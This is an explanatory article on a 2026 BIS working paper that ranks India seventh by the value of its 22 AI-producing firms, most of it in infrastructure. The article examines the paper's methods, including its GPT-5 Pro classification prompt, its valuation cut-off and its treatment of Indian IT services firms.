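# The BIS finding that India has 22 AI producers but little value in AI models

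## The BIS study and the five layers of the AI supply chain

*The geography of AI firms* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper by Rishabh and Shreeti, counts 22 firms in India that produce artificial intelligence (AI). India ranks seventh in the world by the combined value of these firms, after the United States, China, the euro area (counted as one economy), Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Nearly all of the Indian value belongs to firms in cloud computing and related infrastructure, and hardly any to firms that develop AI models.

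The study counts a firm as an AI producer if it sells AI products or services, or the inputs that go into them. A bank that only uses a chatbot does not qualify. The list also leaves out firms worth $500 million or less, so the 22 Indian producers include only fairly large companies, not every AI start-up in the country.

The strongest wording about India comes from Business Standard's *India hosts 22 AI producers, but cloud services dominate value* (2026), which describes the share of value in cloud and infrastructure as "almost all" and the value in models as "negligible". Rishabh and Shreeti write only that infrastructure firms "contribute the most" to India's total.

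### Where the study comes from

The BIS is a bank for central banks, founded in 1930 and based in Basel, Switzerland. Sixty-three central banks own it, including the Reserve Bank of India, and their countries account for about 95% of world GDP by the BIS's own figure. Its economists also publish a good deal of research.

Economists circulate working papers so that colleagues can use and comment on them, often before a journal version exists. The BIS series carries work by the bank's staff and occasionally by people at central banks or universities, always with a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the bank's. This paper is by Kumar Rishabh, who has posts at HEC Lausanne, the University of Basel and the BIS, and Vatsala Shreeti, who also works at the BIS. The finding about India is theirs, and neither the bank nor its member central banks have endorsed a ranking of India.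 The usual shorthand, "the BIS finds that India...", is therefore a little imprecise, though "the BIS study" is a convenient label.

The paper came out on 20 April 2026, but its figures describe firms and valuations in 2025. A revised version, dated 19 May, adds two charts on the kinds of investment deals AI firms make and keeps the same firm counts and order of countries by value. A day later the press was quoting Rishabh on a different result, that AI firms tend to invest at home, according to the University of Basel's notice *AI investment has a home bias* (2026). Business Standard reported on India's figures on 7 August, and a reader who first saw them that week might well assume they described India in the summer of 2026.

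### From chips to applications

Rishabh and Shreeti sort the firms into five layers of a supply chain, a scheme Shreeti developed earlier with Leonardo Gambacorta, who heads the BIS's emerging markets unit. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (2025), Gambacorta and Shreeti order the layers from hardware up to the programs that people use.

The compute layer is the hardware: chips, circuit boards, servers and networking equipment. Its best-known firm is Nvidia, which designs graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia developed these chips for video games, but AI models also need their ability to do thousands of calculations at once.

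Firms in the infrastructure layer install chips in data centres with electricity and cooling, connect them, and rent out time on them as cloud services. Amazon, through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services, is the largest of these firms. The press usually calls this layer "cloud".

Firms in the data tools layer supply training data, or the software that developers use to train and deploy models. Some pay people to label examples, such as by marking whether a picture shows a tumour, or to rate a model's answers so that the developer can use the ratings in further training. Scale AI, an American company, built its business on labelling.

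The model layer consists of firms, such as OpenAI, that develop general-purpose models. They train these models on large amounts of text, images or sound, and other firms can then adapt them to many tasks. The application layer consists of firms that build AI into products for end users, in medicine, finance, law, education or self-driving cars. One example is GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot.

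Suppose a software company in Bengaluru sells hospitals an application that summarises patients' records. Each time a doctor uses it, the company pays a model developer for the answer. The developer trained the model on data that it gathered or bought, and runs it in a data centre that very possibly belongs to another company. The data centre's owner bought the chips from Nvidia. Some of the hospital's money reaches every layer, but the application layer may be the only Indian one. It therefore matters which layers a country's firms are in, and a count of 22 producers is not very informative by itself.

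### Why some layers have so few firms

Gambacorta and Shreeti explain the structure of each market mainly by fixed costs and economies of scale. A fixed cost is one that a firm pays however much it sells. If a hypothetical model costs $100 million to train and $1 per customer to run, a developer with one million customers spends $101 on each, while a developer with 100 million customers spends $2. The small developer cannot match the large one's price without losing money, so investors will hesitate to back a newcomer.

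Chipmakers competing with Nvidia face a second obstacle, its software. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that Nvidia held more than 90% of the GPU market, with gross margins above 70%. It sells its chips together with CUDA, the software programmers use to work with them, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. A rival therefore has to offer a good chip and persuade programmers to give up tools they already know.

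Similarly, cloud computing customers who want to leave a provider often have to pay a fee to take their data out, and may have to rewrite software they built around that provider's system. The longer BIS paper behind Gambacorta and Shreeti's summary, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025), gives Amazon 31% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. In 2023, the three together had nearly 74% of the market for renting raw computing power, the segment that matters most for AI. *The AI Technology Stack* (2025), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an American think tank, similarly describes this layer as an oligopoly with high capital costs and customers who find it hard to switch. It recommends that governments consider building public cloud services.

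Competition among models is less clear. Gambacorta and Shreeti counted over 300 foundation models on the market, but only 14 firms had made them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 alone took 69% of the world's generative AI revenue in 2023. They also mention DeepSeek, a Chinese model that reportedly cost far less to train than GPT-4. If training gets cheaper, the fixed-cost argument weakens somewhat. All these shares date from 2023 and 2024, and the industry changes quickly, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for who leads today.

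Applications are the easiest layer to enter because a firm can rent everything it needs from the layers below. Even so, one product can dominate a market, as ChatGPT did with 60% of visits to chatbots in 2024.

Nearly all of India's AI value is in the infrastructure layer. This seems odd, because infrastructure is one of the hardest layers to enter, three American companies hold most of it, and India has no leading cloud company. Much of the explanation is that Rishabh and Shreeti count Indian IT services firms such as Wipro as infrastructure, though these firms mostly build and run software systems for clients.

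### What a valuation measures

The ranking that puts India seventh is based on firms' valuations. For a publicly traded firm, valuation means market capitalisation, the share price times the number of shares. A private firm has no daily share price, so the BIS study uses the latest available estimate, which usually comes from what investors paid when the firm last raised money.

A firm's market value reflects the profits investors expect it to make over many years, so it can be high even when the firm sells little. In Rishabh and Shreeti's figures, AI firms accounted for 40% of the market capitalisation of all listed companies in the United States in 2025, but only about 13% of their revenue in 2024. In South Korea the shares were 39% and about 13%. The one-year difference in dates can hardly explain a threefold gap. Rishabh and Shreeti also found that the median price-to-earnings ratio,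 which is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit, was higher for AI firms than for other firms in every economy they examined. They read this as a sign that investors expect AI firms to grow faster. It also means that a dollar of profit typically adds more to a country's total market value if an AI firm earns it.

A valuation also covers the whole firm. Apple counts as an AI firm, and its market value includes the iPhone. Nobody has split such values between AI and everything else, and Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) state in a note to their chart of the largest firms in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* that they do not divide them among layers. To total value by layer, the BIS study assigns each firm's entire market value to the single layer of its core business (its primary role). Wipro's full market value therefore counts as infrastructure, regardless of how much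 of its work involves cloud services or AI.

Market value is a poor guide to technical skill. At the end of 2025, Tesla, which makes most of its money from cars, ranked above OpenAI in the list by Frost and colleagues, even though they place OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at the frontier of model development. China may be a better example. The market value of its technology companies has fallen a good deal since 2020, after the government tightened its rules on competition and data. Over the same years, its engineers got better at building models, and in early 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said Chinese models were rapidly closing the gap with the best American ones.

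The Indian figure still has some use, because valuations are available in a common currency for thousands of firms, while figures for AI revenue and skill are not. But the "seventh in the world" ranking compares what investors would pay for whole companies headquartered in each place, not how much AI those places produce or how good it is.

### Sovereign AI and the largest firms

Rishabh and Shreeti made the list because many governments were deciding which parts of AI production to support without one. Some had adopted a policy of sovereign AI, which means trying to bring AI models, data and computing power under national control. Frost and colleagues cite Britain's Compute Roadmap, the European Union's AI Factories and South Korea's National Sovereign AI Initiative as examples. Yet economists had mostly studied how people and companies use AI. Research on the producers dealt largely with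 listed American companies, which left out private firms and nearly every other country.

Sovereign AI can make a country more resilient, because one that depends on foreign chips, clouds and models can lose access to them in a political quarrel. But it is expensive for each country to build its own. If twenty governments each pay for their own data centres and large model, they pay the same fixed costs twenty times over, and each spreads them over fewer users than a global firm would. Frost and colleagues call this the key trade-off, and suggest that smaller economies may do better in niches such as applications, models adapted to special purposes, or data from a single field.

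The debate in India now also covers where AI models run, as well as who owns them. Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) reports that companies in regulated industries now consider both where they store their data and where a model processes it. A foreign model running in an Indian data centre would partly meet that concern, but it would add nothing to the value of India's AI firms as the BIS study measures it.

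On 23 February 2026, two months before the BIS study, the bank published Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti's paper in its Bulletin, a series of short staff notes. It lists the world's 20 most valuable AI firms, none of which is Indian. Thirteen are American, three Chinese and two South Korean, and the other two are TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. The top seven, all American, were together worth more than twice as much as the other 13. Many of the largest firms work in several layers at once. The publicly listed American ones were active in two layers on average in the early 2000s, and more recently in three to four.

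The Bulletin is not an independent check on the BIS study, because its ranking draws on the same research by two of the same people. India is absent from its list of 20, but a list that short can't show much about the country. Rishabh and Shreeti's list for the BIS study is far longer, with 1,246 firms in 32 economies, including the 22 Indian firms.

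## How the study found and sorted AI firms

There is no official register of AI companies, so Rishabh and Shreeti had to make their own list. They took a long list of candidates from PitchBook, a commercial database of companies and investment deals, and then narrowed it. They used PitchBook because it covers private as well as listed firms and reaches well beyond the United States.

### From PitchBook to 1,246 firms

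PitchBook's researchers tag companies by line of business. Rishabh and Shreeti started with the companies tagged "AI and machine learning", "Big Data" or "Cloud and DevOps". (DevOps, short for development and operations, means building software and keeping it running.) Using the AI tag alone would have left out much of the supply chain, since a company that designs chips or runs data centres often carries only one of the other two. But using all three also brings in many companies that merely use AI or have nothing to do with it.

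The researchers used GPT-5 Pro, a large language model from OpenAI, to classify each company from its PitchBook description as a producer of AI, a user of AI or unrelated to AI, and kept only the producers. They then reviewed each economy by hand over several rounds, deciding cases where the description had given the model too little information and adding firms that the PitchBook tags had missed. A well-known company with the wrong tags could therefore still be included, but an obscure one was probably included only if a reviewer happened to know of it.

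The study also kept only firms valued above $500 million because, according to a footnote, the data on less valuable firms are relatively poor. That left 1,246 firms in 32 economies, or 25 if the euro area counts as one.

Rishabh and Shreeti do not report how many companies they started with, how many GPT-5 Pro rejected, or how many they added by hand. So nobody outside the project can tell whether India's 22 AI producers came mostly from the tags or from the reviewers' own knowledge.

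### The classification prompt

GPT-5 Pro also did the first sorting into layers, using a prompt printed in full in the paper's appendix. The model handled one company at a time and saw only a short description and some keywords. Rishabh and Shreeti told it to use no outside knowledge, and the input has no separate field for the company's name. This should help the model treat famous and obscure companies more equally, but a label can be no more accurate than PitchBook's few lines of text.

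The rule they stress most is to classify a company by what it does, even if the description never mentions AI. The model had to choose among seven labels. Five are the layers of the supply chain:

| Layer | What the prompt lists under it |
|---|---|
| Compute | Chips and their manufacture, packaging, assembly and testing; circuit boards and servers; networking equipment sold as a product |
| Infrastructure | Cloud hosting; data centres; managed computing clusters; networks that deliver web content from nearby servers; telecoms and internet providers; managed networking services |
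| Data tools | Datasets and data licensing; labelling and human feedback; synthetic data; databases and data warehouses; tools for running, monitoring and evaluating models |
| Models | Large language models and other foundation models; embeddings (text or images turned into lists of numbers); training and fine-tuning; inference (running a trained model); access to models for other companies' software |
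| Applications | Software and other products for end users, usually sold by subscription or as a package |

The other two labels are "other", for companies clearly outside the supply chain (the prompt's examples are mattresses, food and clothing), and "unclassified", for descriptions with too little information.

Some of these categories are wider than the definitions in the body of the paper. The body limits the model layer to firms that develop general-purpose models, while the prompt also includes firms that only fine-tune models or run them for customers. A narrow definition therefore can't explain why India has so little value in models.

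The infrastructure layer, which the press calls "cloud", also includes more than cloud companies. A mobile phone network fits the prompt's list for that layer just as well. No layer's list includes IT consulting, and the study puts Indian IT services firms under infrastructure as the closest fit.

Under the prompt, each company gets exactly one primary role and, if the description clearly supports it, one secondary role. Even Alphabet, Google's parent company, can therefore have at most two. In the related BIS Bulletin, however, Frost and colleagues allowed a firm up to five layers, including those in which it builds only for its own use.

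The model also had to set two flags to 0 or 1. The producer flag is 1 only if the description uses an explicit AI term and makes clear that the company offers AI to customers. The user flag is 1 only if the description states that the company uses AI itself, without clearly selling it. If the description never mentions AI, both flags are 0. Unlike the role, which depends on the company's business, the flags depend heavily on how the description is worded.

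### Two invented companies

Suppose PitchBook describes a company that assembles and tests chips for makers of phones, cars and network equipment. The keywords are "semiconductor packaging" and "wafer testing", and AI does not come up. Packaging and testing are on the list for compute, so compute is the primary role. The text supports no second line of business, so the secondary role stays empty, and both flags are 0.

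The PitchBook description of a patient-record software company might say that its software uses machine learning to summarise a patient's history and warn of dangerous drug combinations, and that hospitals pay for it by subscription. The company's primary role would be applications, because the prompt keeps a product in that layer when AI is one of its features. Its producer flag would be 1, because the description names machine learning and the company sells it to customers, and its user flag would be 0. If the description of the same product left out machine learning, the primary role would still be applications, but both flags would be 0.

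The paper leaves unclear whether either company would make the final list. According to the main text, GPT-5 Pro sorted companies into producers, users and unrelated firms, but the printed prompt doesn't include that three-way choice, and the flags are the closest thing to it. If Rishabh and Shreeti had dropped every company with a producer flag of 0, they would have lost the chip packager and every other supplier whose description doesn't mention AI, which would have made their rule about looking past AI language fairly pointless. More likely, they either counted a role in the supply chain as production or selected companies with a separate prompt that the paper does not print.

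If a role alone was enough, the definition of an AI producer is broad. A telecoms company with PitchBook's Cloud tag could qualify without doing anything specific to AI, and its entire value would be counted under infrastructure. A strict reading of the flags would shrink the compute and infrastructure layers the most, because descriptions of companies in those layers are the least likely to mention AI. The ambiguity is serious for India, where nearly all the value is in infrastructure.

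The study could also have missed the chip packager at an earlier step, because a company that seals chips into protective cases may well have none of the three PitchBook tags. In that case, only the manual review could have added it.

### Whole firms and headquarters

The study assigns a firm's entire value to its primary role, which has odd effects for companies with several businesses. A conglomerate worth $60 billion might make steel, run supermarkets and own data centres that would be worth $3 billion by themselves. If its description leads with the data centres, the study may class it as infrastructure and add $60 billion to its country's AI total, but if the description leads with steel, the study may class it as "other" and add nothing. The method can't count just the $3 billion, which is the figure a reader would want.

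The study assigns no value to a firm's secondary role. If a large Indian IT company trained an excellent language model as a sideline, India's total for the model layer would not change. "Negligible" value in models therefore means that Indian firms above the cut-off whose main business is models account for hardly any value. Smaller developers, and larger firms with another core business, could still be building models.

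Frost and colleagues say in a single note that they do not split valuations and that they define a firm's location as its headquarters. The working paper is less explicit on both points. It calculates each layer's share of value from firms' primary roles and describes no step for dividing a firm. This implies that each firm is valued as a whole, although Rishabh and Shreeti never state this explicitly.

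The study describes firms only as "based" or "located" in an economy and defines neither term. The best reading is still that both refer to a firm's headquarters, partly because the Bulletin's chart draws on an earlier draft of the same study. Sorting firms by legal registration would also give strange results, since Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, are registered in the Cayman Islands.

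Under the headquarters rule, a software company that started in Chennai and moved its head office to California counts as American, even if most of its engineers stayed in Chennai. India's total includes the worldwide business of Indian companies, including what they earn from American clients, but excludes data centres and laboratories that foreign companies own in India.

For the charts that compare AI firms with all listed companies, Rishabh and Shreeti used accounts from S&P Global, a financial data company, and kept only ultimate parent companies to avoid counting subsidiaries twice. They don't mention doing the same for the PitchBook valuations behind the ranking, though they may well have. If they didn't, and the list includes both a parent company and its separately listed subsidiary, part of the subsidiary's value would count twice in the totals.

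### The $500 million cut-off

A high cut-off favours countries whose AI industry consists of a few big companies. Suppose two countries each have an AI industry worth $10 billion, but one has two firms worth $5 billion each and the other has a hundred worth $100 million each. The BIS study would record two firms and $10 billion for the first country, and nothing for the second. Its maps would show the second country in grey, like a country with no AI industry, and its statistical tests would also treat it as having none.

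The cut-off probably distorts India's count much more than its total value. Forty missing start-ups worth $100 million each would nearly triple the count, from 22 to 62, but would add only $4 billion, and a single large listed company can be worth several times that. The omission matters most for measuring how much work is going on in a young field. In September 2025, for example, the Indian government chose eight more start-ups to build language models under its IndiaAI Mission (Aryan, *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*). A start-up worth $50 million could train a good model under such a programme and still be left out of the study.

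Business Standard reported the cut-off in the second paragraph of its article, but its headline gives the number 22 without it. The article also presents the study as filling a gap in data on how many "genuine AI-producing companies" a country hosts, though the study fills only part of that gap.

Private firms near the valuation cut-off are especially hard to sort, because their valuations can stay the same for years between funding rounds. The list can therefore leave out firms that have grown a lot since their last round and keep firms that have shrunk. A company that has funded its growth from profits and never sold shares to outside investors may have no valuation to record. Sarvam, an Indian model developer, has since passed the cut-off, so the list was already becoming outdated when the Indian press reported on it.

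Rishabh and Shreeti's reason for the cut-off is still fair. Poor data on small firms would bring its own errors, which could well be worse in some countries than in others. But the paper doesn't repeat the count at other cut-offs, say $250 million and $1 billion, which would have shown how much the choice matters.

### An unknown error rate

A short description can mislead in several ways. It may be out of date and omit that a data centre operator has started to train models. It may repeat a company's advertising, and describing a payroll program as "AI-powered" can change the producer flag from 0 to 1. Or it may be too vague to show whether a company runs its own cloud or helps clients use somebody else's.

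Rishabh and Shreeti do not report how often the sorting went wrong. They say in the appendix that they manually reviewed a random subset of the classifications, but not how large the subset was or how many labels they had to change. The usual remedy is to have two people label a few hundred companies without seeing the model's answers, then report how often they agreed with each other and with the model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends validation in its subtitle.

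Even a published error rate would leave India's results uncertain. If 5% of the primary roles were wrong, that would be about 62 firms worldwide and one in India. The mistake would hardly matter if it involved the smallest of the 22 Indian firms, but it could change India's division among the layers considerably if it involved the largest. A random check would also be unlikely to catch it, because a sample of 100 firms from the final list would contain fewer than two Indian firms on average. The study's review of each economy by hand is a real strength and a better safeguard for a country with few firms, but the paper gives no results from it either.

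There is a smaller doubt about the model's settings. Rishabh and Shreeti write that they set GPT-5 Pro's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the same input should give nearly the same output each time. But Braintrust, a company that sells tools for testing AI software, tells its customers to remove the temperature setting for GPT-5 Pro because OpenAI's system does not accept it. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from a smaller model in the same family, which allows only the default temperature of 1.

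The dates don't quite match either. The paper says the model was released in August 2025, but the only developer version in OpenAI's *GPT-5 pro* documentation dates from 6 October. The researchers may have used a different GPT-5 model, or software that dropped the setting without a warning. None of this matters for an obvious case such as Nvidia, but a second run might have labelled borderline firms differently.

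The labels will soon be difficult to check because OpenAI is shutting down developers' standard access to GPT-5 Pro on 11 December 2026, less than eight months after the paper came out. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead, but anyone who runs the prompt on the newer model will struggle to tell whether a changed label reflects a mistake in 2025 or a different model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* advises researchers to start with small, open models. One advantage of an open model is that researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later, whatever its developer decides.

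### What readers can check

Rishabh and Shreeti write that their dataset is publicly available, and the BIS's summary of the paper describes the public data as "country-level". Readers can get the figures for each economy, but not the list of 1,246 firms behind them. The paper doesn't give a reason, but it may be PitchBook's licence, since PitchBook charges for its data.

Company-level data can be made public. The *Documentation* for the Private-Sector AI Indicators, a dataset from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a free download with figures on research, patents and hiring for hundreds of named companies. The observatory stopped updating the dataset in May 2026, and the figures measure AI activity, so they can't replace the BIS study's valuations. But readers can look up a company's figures and object if they think they are wrong.

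The BIS paper does not list the 22 Indian firms. It names only two, Wipro and HCL Technologies, as examples of firms that were hard to classify. A PitchBook subscriber could apply the same tags and cut-off to get a list of candidates, but would still have to guess which firms the reviewers added or removed. Readers also cannot tell whether a particular Indian model developer is missing because of its valuation or tags, or because the study filed it under applications.

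## What firm counts and valuations show about India

Rishabh and Shreeti count 1,246 AI producers, with nearly 700 in the United States and around 250 in China. India and Canada each have 22, less than 2% of the total. The table shows the ten economies with the most firms, their firm counts and their ranks by total valuation. Taiwan appears in the paper as "Chinese Taipei".

| Economy | AI producers in 2025 | Place by total valuation |
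|---|---|---|
| United States | nearly 700 | 1st |
| China | around 250 | 2nd |
| Euro area | 59 | 3rd |
| Israel | 42 | 11th to 15th |
| United Kingdom | 40 | 8th |
| Japan | 26 | 6th |
| India | 22 | 7th |
| Canada | 22 | 9th |
| Taiwan | 20 | 4th |
| South Korea | 15 | 5th |

The valuation rankings follow the order in the paper's text, which ends with Australia in tenth place. Israel ranks somewhere below Australia but appears in the paper's charts of the top 15 economies.

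India ranks seventh both by number of AI producers, tied with Canada, and by their total value. The matching ranks are partly a coincidence, because different economies are ahead of India on each measure. Taiwan and South Korea have fewer AI producers than India but a higher total value because of a few giant chipmakers. Frost and colleagues list Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix among the world's 20 most valuable AI firms. Israel and the United Kingdom have nearly twice as many AI producers as India but a lower total value.

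### India, Israel and the size of the economy

India's firms are worth more in total than Israel's, though there are only about half as many, so the average Indian firm on the list must be worth at least 1.9 times the average Israeli one. But Israel has about 10 million people and India more than 1.4 billion, so Israel has one AI producer for roughly every 240,000 people and India has one for every 65 million.

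Comparing valuations with GDP also changes the ranking. In 2025 Taiwan's AI firms were worth more than twice the country's GDP, American firms about as much as American GDP, and South Korean firms about half of South Korea's. Japan, Israel and China followed far behind. Rishabh and Shreeti include India in their chart but don't mention it in this part of the text. A country as large as India can rank seventh in dollars even if its AI industry is small relative to its economy.

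India does better in a much broader count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted 37,664 AI companies worldwide, about 30 times as many as the BIS study. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) reports that the United States had 13,725 of them and China 6,003, and that the United Kingdom, India and Canada were the rest of the top five. Israel, which has nearly twice as many AI producers as India in the BIS study, is not in the top five. The BIS study's $500 million cut-off probably explains part of the reversal, because India has many small software companies. The academy may also define an AI company more loosely.

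### What seventh place rests on

The ranking treats the euro area as one economy and places it third. Counting its members separately raises the number of economies from 25 to 32, so eight members must have at least one AI producer. With those eight ranked separately, India would stay seventh if exactly one of them had a higher total than India, and would drop to eighth or lower if two or more did. The Netherlands very likely has a higher total, because its chipmaking-equipment company ASML is among the world's 20 most valuable AI firms and no Indian firm is. Germany may also have a higher total if the list includes the software company SAP.

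India's rank by number of firms depends less on this choice. The euro area has 59 AI producers in total, so at most two of its members can have more than 22, since three would need at least 69. India would rank between joint sixth and joint eighth.

The ranking also depends on a few large listed companies. AMFI, the association of Indian mutual funds, gives HCL Technologies (HCLTech) an average market value of Rs 3.7 trillion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $40 billion, which is 80 times the study's cut-off. Lokmat Times reported December 2025 market values of Rs 11.9 trillion (about $133 billion) for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Rs 6.8 trillion (about $76 billion) for Infosys, the two largest Indian IT services firms. Rishabh and Shreeti don't say whether TCS or Infosys is on their list, but both companies do the same kind of work as HCLTech and Wipro, which are on it.

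The paper's text gives no dollar total for India. An appendix chart shows India's total as a bar, but on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. Economies whose totals differ several times over can therefore look fairly close.

Companies listed on the National Stock Exchange of India were worth a total of Rs 474 trillion ($5.3 trillion) at the end of 2025 (NSE, 2026). Rishabh and Shreeti report that AI firms made up less than 15% of total market capitalisation outside the United States and South Korea. India's listed AI firms were therefore worth at most about $0.8 trillion.

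India's total must be higher than that of the United Kingdom, which ranks one place below it. The UK total presumably includes Arm, a Cambridge-based chip designer worth about $116 billion at the end of 2025, and 39 other firms worth more than $500 million each, for a total of at least $135 billion. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech would contribute about $250 billion to India's total, so a figure of a few hundred billion dollars seems likely.

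India's rank might depend on whether its total includes a single telecoms company, Bharti Airtel. Airtel was worth about $134 billion in December 2025, roughly as much as TCS. Telecoms providers can count as infrastructure, so Airtel may be on the list, but the published paper doesn't show whether it is.

### The paper's wording and the newspaper's

The paper's only statement about how India's AI value divides among the layers is that infrastructure firms "contribute the most", which could mean a share of 90% or 35%. Business Standard makes the much stronger claim that infrastructure accounts for "almost all" of the value and models for a "negligible" share. It also describes India's presence in compute as "thin".

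The newspaper probably took this from a chart that shows each of the top 15 economies as a bar divided by layer in proportion to value, which makes it easy to see when one colour fills nearly the whole bar. The surrounding text supports this reading, since it describes most economies as "not very diversified" by value, except the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

The smallest parts of a bar are much harder to judge by eye. "Negligible" could mean one modest model developer or none, and Rishabh and Shreeti don't say whether models are the primary role of any of the 22 firms. They name the United States, China, the euro area, Japan and the United Kingdom only as examples of economies with firms in every layer, so India may or may not be another.

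According to Business Standard, the authors also note that the concentration in infrastructure is "largely an artefact" of classifying IT services firms such as Wipro and HCLTech as infrastructure. The paper's wording is milder, with a footnote stating only that some subjectivity is unavoidable and that "interpretation can differ". The stronger wording may come from Shreeti's presentation of the paper at ICRIER, an economic policy think tank in New Delhi, on 5 August 2026, two days before the article appeared.

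The large share of India's AI value in infrastructure can fairly be called an artefact of classification. If IT services firms hold most of that value, and their layer is a judgement call, another researcher could reasonably move most of it to applications. The low value in models is a more robust finding, at least for firms above the cut-off, because no sensible reclassification would make models the core business of Wipro or HCLTech.

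The article's subheading is also confusing because it describes India's presence in "computing infrastructure" as thin, although infrastructure is the layer where India has nearly all its value. The body of the article correctly uses "compute" instead.

The paper's summaries also need checking. In the paragraph on value by layer, Rishabh and Shreeti list the United Kingdom among the economies with most of their AI value in compute, but two sentences later they list it among those with most in applications. Compute is more likely to be right, given Arm's size. The contradiction was in their first version, dated 15 April, and they did not correct it in May. They also write in the abstract that AI firms in all economies strongly prefer to invest at home, but in the body they make exceptions for India, Canada and Sweden.

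India's count and rank are the same in both versions, and nothing in the text contradicts them. But the sentence about India's layers comes between two conflicting statements about the United Kingdom, so anyone relying on it should check it against the chart.

### The diversification index

Rishabh and Shreeti use a diversification index to measure how evenly an economy's AI value is spread across five layers. They square each layer's share of the value, add up the squares and subtract the sum from one.

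Suppose infrastructure holds 90% of a country's AI value, and compute and applications hold 5% each. (These shares and the others below are invented.) The squares of the shares are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.815. Subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 0.185. If each of the five layers holds 20%, the squares sum to 0.2 and the index is 0.8, the highest possible value. If one layer holds everything, the index is 0. The index is also the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of AI value belong to different layers.

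The text gives no index for India, and the available descriptions fit a wide range of values. "Almost all" might mean 98% in infrastructure and 1% in each of two other layers, which gives an index of 0.04. "Contribute the most" would also be true of a country with 40% in infrastructure and 30%, 20% and 10% in three other layers, which gives an index of 0.70.

Assigning each firm's whole value to one layer can make a country look more concentrated than it is. In the 90-5-5 example, suppose that half of the infrastructure firms' value comes from applications. Splitting their value accordingly would leave 45% in infrastructure, 50% in applications and 5% in compute, and the index would rise from 0.19 to about 0.55. Moving the same firms whole to applications would instead leave 95% in applications and 5% in compute, and the index would fall to about 0.10. Relabelling India's IT services firms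 would therefore change the country's apparent speciality without making it look any more diverse.

The index also treats all layers alike. A country with all its AI value in models would score 0, the same as a country with all of it in IT services, although losing access to a foreign supplier's models would affect the two very differently.

Rishabh and Shreeti compared the index with several features of each economy, after allowing for differences in GDP. Economies tended to score higher if their universities and businesses worked together more closely, or if the International Monetary Fund rated them as better prepared for AI. Economies with a larger share of manufacturing tended to score lower. They suggest that a strong manufacturing sector may shift a country's AI industry towards compute and infrastructure, which both need a lot of hardware.

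That explanation fits Taiwan and South Korea, but it fits India rather poorly because manufacturing is a modest part of India's economy and the firms in its infrastructure layer mostly sell the work of programmers and consultants. The comparison also covers at most 25 economies, too few to separate the effect of manufacturing from that of other differences between them.

### Revenue, capital spending and share prices

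AI firms accounted for less than 6% of listed companies' revenue in India in 2024, compared with about 13% in the United States and South Korea. Rishabh and Shreeti also put the share below 6% in China, the euro area, Japan and Israel, so the figure doesn't show that India is behind any of them.

The gap is wider in capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. AI firms accounted for 23% of it in the United States and 26% in South Korea, but less than 5% in the other economies, where the share has hardly changed. In those two leading countries, AI firms' share of capital spending was about twice their share of revenue, as expected of companies that build data centres and chip factories.

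The text gives only upper limits for India, so the same comparison isn't possible. Still, less than 5% is a low share for a country whose AI value is supposedly in data centres and cloud services. It would be less surprising for companies whose main expense is salaries. The figures cover only listed companies and leave out private start-ups.

As in the other economies, AI firms in India had a higher median price-to-earnings ratio than other Indian companies, and their median was higher in 2017–24 than in 2010–16. The Indian median is based on few companies, since there are only 22 AI producers and the private ones have no share price. But the rise matters for the ranking because a firm that earns $1 billion a year adds $20 billion to its country's total if investors pay 20 times its profit, and $30 billion if they pay 30 times, even if it sells the same services.

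By 1 October 2026, the Nifty IT index of large Indian IT companies had fallen 27% since the start of the year, twice as much as the broader Nifty index of large companies, according to a Reuters report on Zerodha's *Tech Mahindra* page. A fall of that size would reduce the combined value of TCS, Infosys and HCLTech from about $250 billion to a little over $180 billion, before any change in the exchange rate. Arm's value had risen to about $133 billion by February. Repeating Rishabh and Shreeti's ranking at current prices could well put the United Kingdom seventh and India eighth.

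## What company accounts say about India's "cloud" firms

Rishabh and Shreeti explain in a footnote why they count Indian IT services firms such as Wipro and HCLTech as infrastructure. They describe the two companies' work as "closer to systems integration and cloud consulting" than to building or running cloud platforms. Systems integration means getting a client's programs, databases and machines, often from different suppliers, to work together. Rishabh and Shreeti still chose infrastructure because both companies earn money from cloud services and no other layer fits better.

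Anyone can check that choice against the companies' own accounts. HCLTech's accounts are more useful because the company publishes a separate figure for AI.

### What HCLTech and Wipro sell

HCLTech earned Rs 1.3 trillion ($14.7 billion) in the year to March 2026. HCLTech's *Management Discussion and Analysis*, part of its annual report, puts IT and business services at 74% of that revenue, engineering and research for clients at 17%, and the company's own software products at 9.5%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the segments sell to each other.)

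HCLTech's largest segment covers writing and maintaining clients' applications, running their networks and cloud systems, and back-office work such as finance and customer service. Only the network and cloud work resembles the BIS study's infrastructure layer. HCLTech reports revenue for the segment as a whole, so an outsider can't tell how much of it comes from cloud services.

HCLTech spent 57% of its revenue on its staff, who numbered about 227,000. Another 14% went to outside consultants and suppliers, including firms that host clients' systems, so HCLTech buys some of the hosting that the word "cloud" suggests it provides. Power and fuel accounted for 0.3%. Net spending on property, equipment and intangible assets such as software was Rs 14 billion (about $160 million), which was 1.1% of revenue and a tenth of what HCLTech paid in dividends.

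Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud platform, spent about $65 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2025, or 23% of its revenue of about $282 billion. Much of that revenue comes from Windows, Office and other software, so the share for the cloud business alone was probably higher. A company that rents out computing power has to keep buying computers and buildings to house them, while HCLTech mostly has to hire and train people.

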